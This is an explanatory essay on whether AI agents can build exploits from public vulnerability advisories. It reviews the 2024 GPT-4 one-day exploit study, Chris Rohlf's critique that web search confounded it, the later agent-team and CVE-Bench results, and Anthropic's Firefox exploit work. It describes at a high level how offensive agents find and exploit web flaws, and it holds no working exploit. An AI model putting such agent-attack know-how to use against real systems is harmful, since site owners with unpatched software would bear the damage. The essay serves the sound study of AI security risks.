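# AI agents exploiting software vulnerabilities from public advisories: when new information is enough

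## Advisories, exploits, and knowing that versus knowing how

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend, such as hand over private records or run a stranger's commands. When a vulnerability becomes public, the software's maker or a security organisation usually publishes an advisory that describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and, in most cases, gives the fix. Users need advisories to know that they should update, but attackers read them too. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether AI agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools such as a terminal or a browser, can work out an attack from an advisory. This matters in practice because many machines go unpatched for weeks. Researchers are also interested in how far an AI system can gain new abilities from text alone after its training has ended.

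Attacks on a vulnerability often begin with a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers the flaw, often just crashing the software. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as access or control, and can take much more work to develop. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) accepted a proof of concept for part of the Firefox browser if it crashed the vulnerable version and left the repaired one running. An exploit had to read a secret from a file that the browser's protections should have blocked it from reading.

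### From discovery to the installed patch

Tutor LMS is a plugin that adds online courses to websites built with WordPress. About 100,000 sites had it installed in April 2025, according to the *Tutor LMS* page of Wordfence, a company that sells security software for WordPress. The researcher Villu Orav found a serious flaw in it that became public in May 2024 as CVE-2024-4223. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number and a short description.

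A flaw that a program's maintainers do not know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. Someone who finds one can keep it, sell it, publish it or report it privately. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), which mediates between finders and vendors, recommends a private report. Its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the ideal sequence. The finder writes to the vendor, who checks the report and replies with a date for a fix. The finder may test the patch before its release. Both sides draft advisories, exchange them for comment, and publish on the agreed day. The CVE record follows soon after, and then the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds its own entry with extra information such as a severity score.

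The public record of CVE-2024-4223 has no dates for the private stage, but a later flaw in the paid version of the same plugin gives an idea of it. A researcher reported the later flaw to Wordfence on 30 December 2025, five days after the vendor had introduced it by mistake. Wordfence's *30,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Authentication Bypass Vulnerability in Tutor LMS Pro* (2026) gives the timeline. Wordfence confirmed the flaw and told the vendor, Themeum, on 14 January. The next day, Wordfence gave its paying customers a firewall rule that blocked attacks. Themeum acknowledged the report on 16 January and released a patch on 30 January. Sites on Wordfence's free plan got the firewall rule on 14 February. For a month, a handful of people knew how to get into any account on the affected sites, including administrators' accounts, while most of the sites' owners did not know about the flaw.

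For the last 16 days of that month, the vendor knew about the flaw, so it was no longer strictly a zero-day, but nobody had disclosed it. People in the field call this period an embargo. It protects users only while the flaw stays secret. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and four partner agencies warn against long embargoes because attackers may find the same flaw independently and a leak becomes more likely as more people take part.

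The patch, disclosure and database entries for CVE-2024-4223 all came out within three days. According to the CVE Program's entry, *CVE-2024-4223* (2024), Wordfence reserved the number on 26 April 2024, which suggests that the company had the report by then. Themeum released version 2.7.1, which fixed the flaw, on 14 May. The flaw was disclosed on 15 May. The CVE record was published on the morning of 16 May, and the NVD's entry followed less than an hour later.

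Once disclosed, the flaw was an N-day, a public vulnerability that some users have not yet patched. N is the number of days since disclosure. Papers from 2024 and 2025 often use the term "one-day" instead, as in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its reaching the machines that need it. For a site still on version 2.7.0, the gap opened when the patch was published on 14 May, a day before the disclosure. A published patch can reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the code before and after the update and work out what mistake it corrected. Security specialists call this patch diffing.

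Organisations are slow to patch vulnerabilities. Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations found that the median time to fully patch one was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. In 2025 those organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit. Such delays were bearable, to the extent that they were, because attackers needed time as well. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw of 2023 took about two weeks, and that 16 of the 25 N-days in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. These are a few well-known cases and one small sample, so they give only a rough sense of the old pace. Still, if defenders take six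 weeks to patch and attackers take four to develop an exploit, anything that speeds up the attackers matters a good deal.

### What the public description contains

The official description of CVE-2024-4223 is two sentences long. It identifies the product as the Tutor LMS plugin for WordPress, the affected versions as all those up to and including 2.7.0, and the flaw as "a missing capability check on multiple functions". A capability check is the step where WordPress confirms that the person making a request has permission to make it. The description also gives the effect of the flaw, which is that attackers can add, change or delete data without logging in.

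That is enough for a site owner, who has to know whether the plugin is installed, which version it is, and how urgent the update is. An attacker needs much more. The description does not identify which of the plugin's many functions lack the check, what form a request must take to reach them, what data it must carry, or how to tell whether an attempt has worked. Fang and colleagues observe that many disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, so an attacker has to recreate the steps. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, coordinated disclosures typically leave out critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow attackers down.

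Withholding more detail would also hurt defenders. Themeum's *Release notes* for Tutor LMS version 2.7.1 list the repair as one of seven items, between a conflict with a shopping plugin and some "Class Not Found" errors. The whole entry is "Resolved critical security vulnerabilities". The extreme case is a silent fix, in which the vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it. CISA and its partners advise vendors against silent fixes and cite CERT/CC's warning that users are far less likely to install them widely. Advisory writers therefore try to tell defenders enough to act without saving attackers much work, and the short, general style of CVE descriptions is roughly the compromise they have reached.

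The severity score in the record adds little for an attacker. Wordfence rated the flaw critical, at 9.8 out of 10. CISA, which uses a different method, added its assessment on the day the record came out. It reported that the flaw had no known exploitation, was not easy to automate, and had only a partial technical impact. Neither rating shows where in the code the mistake is.

The work needed to build an exploit is a better measure of what the description omits. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 40 critical web vulnerabilities, and its worked example is CVE-2024-4223, with the official description slightly reworded. To make sure that each task had a solution, the researchers first exploited every flaw themselves. This took 5 to 24 person-hours per vulnerability, including setting up the software. For CVE-2024-4223, they used the published patch to help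 locate the flaw. They describe CVE descriptions in general as "often brief and high-level", and report that agents given one must still explore several options to understand the flaw.

The patch was easy to find because the CVE record links to it. In GCVE's *CVE-2024-4223* (2024), a copy of the record with the NVD's additions, the link to the code change is labeled "Patch" and appears next to a link to Wordfence's advisory. "The public information about a vulnerability" can therefore mean the two-sentence description alone, or the description plus the pages the record links to. An agent with only the description has a harder task than one that can follow the links. This difference matters whenever an experimenter reports that an agent had "the CVE description".

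### Agents, weights and context

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that were adjusted in training and store whatever the model learned. They do not change in ordinary use. The context is the text the model can read while it works: the user's request, any documents, and everything that has happened so far in the session. It is lost when the session ends unless someone has saved it. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

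The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions, the tools and sometimes a memory. In a typical agent, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes the next command. Zhu and colleagues let this cycle run up to 30 times per attempt. The agent therefore collects information as it goes. An error message from a website, for example, was in neither the weights nor the original instructions, but the model can take account of it when writing the next command.

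Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. Fang and colleagues give 6 November 2023 as the cutoff of the GPT-4 model in their experiments. CVE-2024-4223 became public six months later, so that model's weights could not contain its description. The model could still have used the description if somebody had pasted it into the context or the agent had looked it up. Finding documents during a task and placing them in the context is called retrieval, and web search is its most familiar form.

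Benchmark designers use "zero-day" and "one-day" in a slightly different sense from the security field. In the "zero-day" version of a CVE-Bench task, the agent gets the address of a website and a list of eight possible goals, such as logging in as the administrator, but no information about the flaw. In the "one-day" version, it also gets the NVD's description. Both versions use the same flaw, which has been public for months. "Zero-day" here refers only to what the agent was told, and a model with a late enough cutoff might have been trained on the advisory.

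### Knowing that and knowing how

A person may know that a bowline is a knot that makes a loop which won't slip under load, and still be unable to tie one. Knowing these facts is declarative knowledge, while being able to tie the knot is procedural knowledge. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous in the 1940s under the names "knowing that" and "knowing how". He was attacking the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first and then applying it. Consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly, so by the same reasoning it would require another rule, and so on forever. At some point there has to be an ability to act that is not itself knowledge of a fact.

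The distinction between knowing that and knowing how is less clear once somebody writes the procedure down. Written instructions can give readers a new skill, but how much they gain depends on the skill they already have. A card with the steps for tying a bowline contains only facts about where the end of the rope goes next, yet a sailor who had never learned the knot could tie it from the card in a minute. The sailor already has the abilities the steps require, such as keeping a loop open with one hand and noticing when it has turned over. A small child with the same card would probably end up with a tangle.

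Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders cannot fully write down and that people learn by practice. For example, a baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, and may write "until smooth and elastic", which is accurate but of limited use to someone who has never touched dough.

The description of CVE-2024-4223 is almost purely declarative, giving the product, the affected versions and the kind of mistake. A published exploit is closer to a written procedure. Both reach a language model as text in the context, so saying that an agent "was given information" can mean very different amounts of help. An agent with a finished exploit has little to do beyond running it and fixing what breaks, while an agent with two sentences about a missing check has to find the right functions, work out how to reach them and recognise success. That know-how has to come from the model's weights, the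 tools in the harness, or trial and error during the session.

The subject matters beyond computer security because it bears on how capable AI can become. Some people expect a system that cannot learn new skills after training to stay limited, and therefore not very dangerous, no matter what it reads. Vulnerability advisories look like a counterexample. Fang and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 vulnerabilities when given their descriptions and 1 of 15 without them. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so a few sentences of fact appear to have made the difference.

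## The 2024 experiment and the dispute over what the agent was given

The figures of 13 and 1 come from an April 2024 paper by Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang, computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Two months earlier, their group had reported that GPT-4 could hack small practice websites. Those sites are much simpler than the software people use, so for the April paper the researchers turned to flaws in real products. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for part of the work.

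### Fifteen flaws and 91 lines of code

Fang and colleagues looked for flaws in open-source software, preferring those that became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff and those that academic papers often cite. They excluded many candidates that they couldn't reproduce on their own machines. Some depended on other, unspecified software, some came in packages that no longer ran, and others had CVE descriptions too vague to work from. Excluding the vague ones matters for the result, because the study tested what an agent can do with a description but left out some of the flaws with the poorest descriptions.

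Most of the 15 flaws are in websites or the software behind them, including WordPress. The rest include one in a tool for running containers, which are sealed-off compartments for programs, and one in a Python package for astronomers. Eight are rated "high" or "critical" in severity. One of the 15, ACIDRain, is an attack on online shops that academics described in 2017. It has no CVE number, so any description the agent received of it did not come from the CVE catalogue.

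The agent took 91 lines of code and followed ReAct, a published version of the usual agent loop. Its 1,056-token prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) included instructions to be creative and not to give up. Its tools were a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a way to create and edit files, and web search. So little code and prompting can't have supplied much hacking skill, so most of it must have come from the model or from what the model read while working.

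The researchers tested ten models in the same agent: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and eight open-weight models, including three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. According to The Register, a technology news site, they had no access to GPT-4's two main commercial rivals, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model got five attempts to exploit each flaw, on copies of the software isolated from real users. The researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked. They counted a flaw as exploited if at least one attempt succeeded, because an attacker needs to get in only once.

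### The results

With the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%) within five attempts. Of the individual attempts, 40% succeeded, or 30 out of 75. The other nine models exploited none of the flaws. Two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, but these scanners don't use written descriptions, so their results should be compared with GPT-4's score without the descriptions.

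That score was one flaw out of 15, or 6.7%. The test was probably harsher than real life in one respect. Zhu and colleagues, from the same lab, later pointed out that the experiment looked for one specific type of attack per flaw, whereas a real attacker would accept any way in. The description told the agent which weakness counted, and finding a different one would presumably have earned no credit.

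The agent failed on two vulnerabilities even when it had the description. It could not navigate the interface of Iris, a web application for security incident response teams. For Hertzbeat, a monitoring tool with a critical flaw, the detailed description was in Chinese while the prompt was in English, and Fang and colleagues suspected that this confused the model.

Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of them, or 82%. It exploited all four of the older ones. The samples are too small for this difference to be meaningful, so the results are not evidence that GPT-4 did better on flaws that might have been in its training data.

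Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in 33.3% of cases, or five of 15, although it could exploit only one of those five. For the 11 flaws after the cutoff, Fang and colleagues give an identification rate of 55.6%, which is impossible with a denominator of 11, since five would be 45.5% and six would be 54.5%. They may have counted only the nine recent flaws that the agent could exploit with a description, because five of nine is 55.6%. The denominator remains unclear, but the headline results don't depend on this figure.

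The average attempt cost $3.52 in model fees, and 40% of attempts worked, so each success cost $8.80 on average. The researchers compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour, and concluded that the agent was about 2.8 times cheaper. Half an hour looks optimistic, since the same lab later needed five hours or more per flaw, including setup, for CVE-Bench. The $8.80 excludes the cost of building the agent and checking its work.

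### How far 15 flaws can be stretched

Both success rates are uncertain because the sample was small. Using Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 96% for 13 successes in 15 (87%), and about 1% to 30% for one success in 15 (7%).

The difference between the two conditions is much more certain than either success rate. The same 15 flaws appeared in both, so at least 12 of them went from failure to success when the agent had the description, and at most one went the other way. If the description made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 500 experiments. The description therefore helped the agent a lot, though this comparison doesn't show how.

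These calculations assume that the 15 flaws were drawn at random from a larger population, but they were not. From the thousands of new CVEs that appear every year, the researchers kept those that had a usable description and were in free software they could get running. Such flaws are probably easier to exploit than most, and a confidence interval does not correct for that. GPT-4 exploited most of these 15 flaws, but that result does not support a percentage for vulnerabilities in general, as some readers assumed it did. For example, Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* opened with the statement that GPT-4 agents can exploit most public vulnerabilities affecting real systems.

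Shanchieh Yang, who directs research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's cybersecurity institute, called the 87% an overstatement in an interview with Gregory (2024). Yang said the result would depend on whether the target was a web service, a print server or a router, and that as a reviewer Yang would have rejected the claim for "too much generalization". Yang also complained that the figure depends on the number of tries, though Fang and colleagues gave both the five-attempt rate and the 40% rate for single attempts. Yang wondered, too, whether a human had helped the agent, which is hard to check from outside because the researchers did not publish the agent's code or the record of its runs.

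### Rohlf's reply

The most damaging criticism came within days. On 21 April 2024, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a long reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He had searched for public exploits for the 15 flaws and found them for 11. The official NVD entry for each of these 11 linked to an exploit, and in many cases the entry was the first result in a Google search. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long.

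Rohlf connected this with the diagram of the agent, which showed web search among its tools. Such an agent can look up a CVE, follow the link in the official entry, and copy what it finds there. On this reading, GPT-4 had acted as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that joined existing pieces of code instead of working out attacks itself, and it still needed several tries.

The objection also weakens the researchers' main safeguard. They had chosen recent flaws so that GPT-4 could not have memorised the attacks in training, but this did not prevent the agent from finding them through its search tool. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the tool made the training cutoff largely irrelevant.

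Rohlf also complained that Fang and colleagues had not stated whether the agent could inspect the vulnerable software's code or only attack it from outside. They had released no prompts, agent code or model outputs, so nobody could verify how the agent had succeeded. Rohlf found the two failures odd for a supposed hacking engine, since GPT-4 easily explained the Chinese-language Hertzbeat advisory when he asked it to, and a better browser connection would probably have solved the problem with Iris.

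This was Rohlf's second dispute with the group. After the February paper, Rohlf (2024) had criticised the researchers in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* for withholding their prompts and for not comparing the agent with existing hacking tools, which already find many of the same flaws by trying large numbers of inputs. In the April paper, the researchers compared the agent with two existing tools but still kept their prompts private.

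Rohlf also concluded more broadly that the models of the day were not dangerous for cybersecurity and that there was little evidence that language models could exploit complex or novel flaws. That view was defensible on the public evidence in April 2024, but it no longer is, because Anthropic has since reported that one of its models built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The narrower objection, about what the 2024 experiment measured, does not depend on what later models can do.

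### Two changes at once

CVE-2024-4223, the Tutor LMS flaw, came out too late to be among the 15, but it shows the problem. An agent given the official description can search for the plugin by name and soon find the patch. Without the description, the agent sees a WordPress site that sells courses. It could search for known WordPress flaws, but it would get an enormous list and not know which entry applied.

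So the description may have helped the agent in two ways, by providing information about the flaw and by supplying words to search for. Fang and colleagues took away both when they removed the description. The drop from 13 to 1 therefore measures the combined loss, and the experiment can't separate the two effects, a problem statisticians call confounding.

To separate the effect of the description from that of web access, the researchers would have needed to test the agent with the description but without the web. If GPT-4 had still exploited a dozen flaws, the description's content would have explained its success, whereas two or three would have meant that it had mainly relied on the pages the description led to. The researchers reported no such run in April, though others have since tested agents without internet access.

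The agent could also have done something between devising an attack and copying one, depending on what a search turned up. It might find a finished exploit, a detailed account of how the flaw works, or only the patch, and each leaves a different amount of work. For the astronomy package, Rohlf pointed to a public write-up so thorough that it would have been surprising if GPT-4 could not extract the steps. Extracting them takes more work than copying code but much less than inventing an attack from a two-sentence description.

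For some flaws, the agent had little left to work out once it had the right information. Rohlf observed that the attack on alf.io, a ticket reservation system, appears to consist of a single web request. The hard part is knowing which address to send it to. The agent exploited this flaw in April, so it presumably learned the address from the description or from a page that the description led to.

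### Rohlf's own trial

Rohlf argued that a true test would give GPT-4 only the CVE description. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf tried this. The attack needed a specific technical detail that the description left out but the public proofs of concept included. That detail indicates that the flaw was the container-tool one that the agent had exploited in April.

This shows that the official text for this one flaw lacked something essential, which makes it more likely that the April agent found the missing piece on the web. But Rohlf describes giving GPT-4 a description and does not mention a terminal, a copy of the vulnerable software, or repeated attempts. An agent with all three might have found the missing detail without the web, by exploring the system and trying things. Someone who asks a chatbot for an exploit gets its first guess, and the April agent's first guesses failed more often than not.

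The trial also covers only one case, which Rohlf may have picked because its description was visibly incomplete. Rohlf gives no prompt or transcript, the same omission the reply criticizes in the original paper. Repeating the trial carefully on all 15 flaws would have settled most of the argument.

### The researchers' side

Fang and colleagues disclosed the search tool in their diagram, and ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* listed search results among the resources the agent could use. Four days before Rohlf's reply, The Register reported, after exchanging emails with Kang, that such agents can follow links in CVE descriptions for more information. It also explained that the team used "CVE description" to mean the advisory that the US agency running the NVD publishes under a CVE number.

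The Hertzbeat failure gives some support to this broader meaning. Official CVE descriptions are in English, so if Chinese text confused the agent, it presumably had more than the short official summary, either because it read the linked advisory or because the researchers had pasted the advisory into its instructions.

Much of the confusion came from retellings of the result. Dark Reading wrote that the agent had "only their security advisories to go on" and mentioned the terminal and the code interpreter but not the search tool. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* got the type of flaw wrong in its headline, but its text correctly said that GPT-4 needed both the full description and further information from embedded links. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still repeated the 87% figure without mentioning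 web search when describing the experiment.

The researchers did not publish the prompts because OpenAI, which had seen the findings before publication, asked them not to. They offered to share the prompts on request and noted that other work in AI and security withholds details for ethical reasons. Rohlf replied that publishing the prompts would have put nobody at risk, since the exploits were already public and attackers probably had similar tools.

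Rohlf is right about the exploits, but OpenAI had a separate reason to worry about a prompt that reliably gets its model to hack things. The researchers could have withheld the prompt and still helped resolve the dispute by listing the web pages the agent opened in each of its 30 successful attempts. That list would show how often those pages included an exploit.

Kang's claims were fairly modest. Kang told Dark Reading that the agent "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". Kang advised organisations to follow ordinary good security practice, and did not think publishing less about vulnerabilities would be a workable defence. The paper goes a little further and raises "the possibility of an emergent capability", meaning one that appears in larger models but not smaller ones. Rohlf rejected this and saw only automation. Kang and Rohlf both describe a system that does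 cheaply what a competent person could already do, but they disagree about how much of the work GPT-4 did itself.

### The nearest thing to an answer

The group does not seem to have replied to Rohlf directly. Adams (2024) wrote about the research for the university's website 11 days after Rohlf's reply. The article, *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, describes the press coverage at length but does not mention the criticism.

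The group's next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), gave a partial answer in June 2024. The researchers built a team of GPT-4 agents in which a planner sends out specialists in different kinds of attack. They tested it on 15 web flaws that all became public after the model's cutoff, without giving it descriptions of them. Whether or not they had Rohlf in mind, this time they addressed the right problem, writing that they had "manually ensured that the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities" by search engine or otherwise.

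For comparison, Fang and colleagues also ran the April agent on the new set, once with descriptions and once without. The team of agents exploited eight of the 15 flaws (53%) within five attempts. The April agent's results are reported only relative to the team's. It did about 1.4 times as well with descriptions and 2.7 times worse without them, which works out to about 11 flaws and about three.

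If the ban on searching also applied to the April agent, descriptions alone would have raised GPT-4's score from about three flaws to 11, which would largely answer Rohlf. But the researchers mention the ban when describing the new team's specialists, and do not state whether it covered the April agent. If that agent kept its search tool, the June comparison has the same confound as the April one. The two sets of flaws also overlap, since Zhu and colleagues count 25 flaws across the two studies and a few must therefore appear in both.

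The lab's later work is more open. For CVE-Bench in 2025, Zhu and colleagues published their data and code, replaced judging by hand with an automatic grader, and described the earlier sets of flaws as limited. Given descriptions of the flaws and five attempts at each, their best agents exploited 13% of the 40. The flaws, agents and rules for success all differed from those in the 2024 experiment, so this result doesn't prove that the 87% was wrong. But it shows how much the success rate can change when the same lab chooses a different set of flaws, which is a good reason not to quote the 87% on its own.

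### What the 2024 results can rule out

The April results rule out chance as an explanation and memory as the main one. GPT-4 could not have learned the nine recent flaws in training, and it exploited almost nothing without the descriptions, so the difference came from text it read during the task. Rohlf's reply depends on this too, since an exploit that the agent finds on the web is also text it reads during the task.

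Copying the exploits that Rohlf found cannot explain all of the agent's successes either. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 flaws, and the agent succeeded on 13, so at least two of its successes were on flaws for which Rohlf found none. One of these is probably ACIDRain. It has no CVE number and therefore no official entry with a link to follow, and the agent had to write code that used what it had found on the site. But ACIDRain had been in the academic literature since 2017, so GPT-4's training data may have included it.

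It is a little surprising that 60% of the agent's attempts failed if it usually had a short working exploit, but GPT-4 in early 2024 was clumsy enough with browsers and terminals to fail at simple things, as it did with Iris. The nine weaker models probably had access to the same public exploits and still failed every time, so even copying took some competence, but their failure tells us little about whether GPT-4 was copying.

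The numbers are consistent with GPT-4 exploiting anywhere from about two to all 13 of the flaws when given the description but no web access. Exploiting all 13 would mean that it can work out an attack from a few sentences about a mistake, which is the impressive result people usually cite. A total of only about two would suggest that it mostly found and followed written instructions. Either ability would count against the idea that a model with fixed weights can do only what it learned in training. But if GPT-4 was mostly following instructions, someone else had already worked out the attacks, and the experiment is much weaker evidence about flaws with no published exploit.

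## What a description contributes to an attack

A description of a vulnerability can give an attacker the location of the flaw (the page, file or function that contains it), the kind of attack to try, and the method for carrying it out. An agent that needs only the first two already has the skill to carry out the attack, while one that also needs the method is relying on the skill of whoever wrote the description.

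How much each detail in a description matters depends on the flaw. The attack on alf.io, the ticket reservation system in the 2024 experiment, needs little beyond the flaw's location. The official description of the Tutor LMS flaw gives its type but not its exact location or the method of attack.

### From a rumour to a finished exploit

Information about a flaw comes in many forms. This table runs from the least helpful to the most.

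| What the attacker has | Location | Kind of attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rumour that a flaw exists | The product only | No | No |
| The kind of flaw | The product only | Yes | No |
| The location | Yes | Sometimes clear from the code | No |
| A description | Roughly | Usually | A little, such as the effect of a successful attack |
| A patch | Exactly | Usually clear from the correction | Often the condition that triggers the flaw |
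| A crashing input | Exactly | Yes | How to trigger the flaw, but not how to gain anything |
| A finished exploit | Exactly | Yes | Yes |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A bare file name would probably be more useful for finding the Tutor LMS flaw than the two official sentences. One form can also lead to another, as a description may have led the 2024 agent to a finished exploit.

Turning a crash into an exploit can take most of the effort. In early 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4.6 model the Firefox flaws it had reported to Mozilla, the browser's maker, and asked the model to turn each one into an attack that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two exploits. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding these flaws than at exploiting them. Browsers have layers of protection that small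 web applications lack, so working out how to exploit a known flaw is a larger part of the problem in a browser than it was for most of the 15 flaws in the 2024 experiment.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases without the descriptions, but it exploited only one of those five. With the descriptions, it succeeded in 13 of 15 cases. If the descriptions had helped it only to find the flaws, it should have succeeded at about the same rate on the flaws it found by itself, exploiting about four of the five.

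Bad luck in which flaws the agent found may explain part of the shortfall, but not all of it. With descriptions, the agent failed only on Iris and Hertzbeat, so it exploited at least three of the five flaws that it also identified without descriptions. Without descriptions, it failed to exploit at least two of those.

The 13-fold gap between the two conditions is the product of two factors. Finding all 15 flaws instead of five would triple the number of exploits, and exploiting 13 in 15 of the flaws found, instead of one in five, would multiply it by about another 4.3. Without a description, the agent found a third of the flaws and exploited a fifth of those it found. These figures slightly favor the view that exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it, although Fang and colleagues conclude that "uncovering a vulnerability is more difficult than exploiting it".

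An agent that has identified a flaw already knows what kind it is and presumably where it is, so the descriptions must have helped in some other way. The agent may have learned how to exploit the flaw, either from the description itself or from pages it found by searching for the CVE number. It may also have become certain that the flaw was there, which would give it reason to keep trying after a few failures instead of moving on.

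A description also saves effort. Fang and colleagues counted an average of 24.3 actions per run with the descriptions and 21.3 without, and suspected that GPT-4's limited context size kept the two numbers close. If an agent has room for only 20-odd actions, every action spent finding the flaw leaves one fewer for exploiting it. Some attacks needed many more, including a successful attack on a WordPress plugin that took 100 steps, 70 of them just to navigate the site.

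Five cases are far too few to settle this, though. The researchers counted a flaw as identified if the agent got it right in at least one of five attempts. If the agent recognised a flaw in only one attempt, it had only one chance to exploit it, so the fair comparison is with the 40% success rate of single attempts. At that rate, the agent would be expected to exploit two of the five flaws, and it would exploit one or none by chance about a third of the time. The expected number is therefore between two and four, depending on how often the agent recognised each flaw, which the researchers don't report.

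The paper also doesn't define "identified". An agent that guesses the right kind of attack but looks at the wrong page has found much less than one that gets both right. However, the flaws an agent can spot unaided are probably easier than average, which makes its failure to exploit four of them more surprising. I think the descriptions probably did more than point the agent to the flaws, but a second set of 15 flaws could easily reverse that conclusion.

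### One kind of attack at a time

Fang and colleagues attribute the agent's low score without descriptions to how it searched. It would list several kinds of attack, choose one, and try variations of it without going back to the list. Their example is a flaw in flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites. The flaw allows cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker gets a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended. An agent that started with SQL injection, an attack on the site's database, could spend the whole attempt on it and never try forgery.

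If this is right, a description helps most by naming the kind of attack, which stops the agent from committing to the wrong one. The agent's poor performance without a description would also be partly due to the harness, which had no way to plan or to start again with a fresh agent. A better harness should then recover much of the lost performance without a description.

The agent-teams paper tested this with a planner, a manager and six specialists. The planner explores the website and decides which pages and kinds of attack look promising. It passes instructions to the manager, which chooses a specialist and can use information from earlier runs to send a specialist back with better instructions. Four specialists each handle one kind of web attack, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one is a generalist. The planner and manager decide what to try next, so no specialist needs to backtrack.

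Later work such as *AutoPentest* (2025) cites the 53% success rate from the preprint of June 2024. The version published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 flaws and gives a lower rate of 42%, or six flaws within five attempts. It reports the other agents' results as ratios. A single GPT-4 agent with descriptions did about 1.8 times as well as the team, which works out to 11 flaws, and a single agent without descriptions did half as well as the team, or three flaws.

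So the team closed three-eighths of the gap between three flaws and 11, which partly supports the researchers' account. The flusity-CMS flaw, which the team exploited, illustrates that account. In one attempt, the cross-site scripting specialist (which tries to plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers) ran three times and exploited a different flaw in the same program on its third run. The SQL injection specialist then failed three times, so a single agent that had settled on SQL injection would have exploited nothing. The forgery specialist then succeeded on its first run.

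But this one attempt included nine runs by specialist agents, so some of the team's advantage may come from having more tries. The specialists also had documents to read and extra tools, including a program that automates SQL injection. MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent system, exploited none of the flaws, so having several agents was not enough by itself.

The remaining gap seems to come largely from not knowing where to attack, which trying more kinds of attack doesn't fix. The team failed on alf.io because the address the attack needs appears nowhere on the website or in the product's public documentation. The April agent had exploited the same flaw with a description. Zhu and colleagues say the team also failed on a database flaw because its address was hard to discover.

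In the published paper, Zhu and colleagues write that the comparison agent received both the description and the "vulnerable endpoints", the specific addresses where a site accepts the requests in question. This gave it an advantage, because official CVE descriptions often omit these addresses. The agent in the April experiment could have received them too, although the April paper mentions only the description. If it did, some of the success that people credit to CVE descriptions came from having the addresses.

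### What the specialists read

The specialists had general texts about their kinds of attack but none about the particular flaws. The published appendix lists 15 documents, including textbooks, tutorials and conference talks, with four each for three of the specialists, two for another and one for the generalist. The main text instead gives five or six per specialist. These documents explain how to carry out a kind of attack but not where a particular flaw is, which is roughly the reverse of a CVE description.

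Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version of the team | Flaws exploited within five attempts, of 14 | Successful single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 18% |
| Without the documents | about 5 | about 9% |
| One generic agent in place of the specialists | about 3 | about 9% |
| Specialists chosen at random, without the hierarchy | about 1 | about 1% |

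Except for the complete team's results, these figures are calculated from ratios in the paper. The documents made individual attempts about twice as likely to succeed but hardly changed which flaws the team could exploit. Deciding what to try, and on which page, mattered much more. The samples are so small that a difference of one flaw means nothing, but the drop from six to one is hard to attribute to chance. It suggests GPT-4 already had most of the general method in those documents but needed help deciding when and where to use it.

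Written instructions can even hinder an attack. When the researchers ran the same team of agents on o3, a later OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, it exploited five of the 14 flaws (36%). In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the target site, and many of these commands produced "404 Not Found" errors. The commands were presumably correct for the examples in the documents, but, as Ryle argued about rules, someone still has to judge how a general instruction applies to a particular case.

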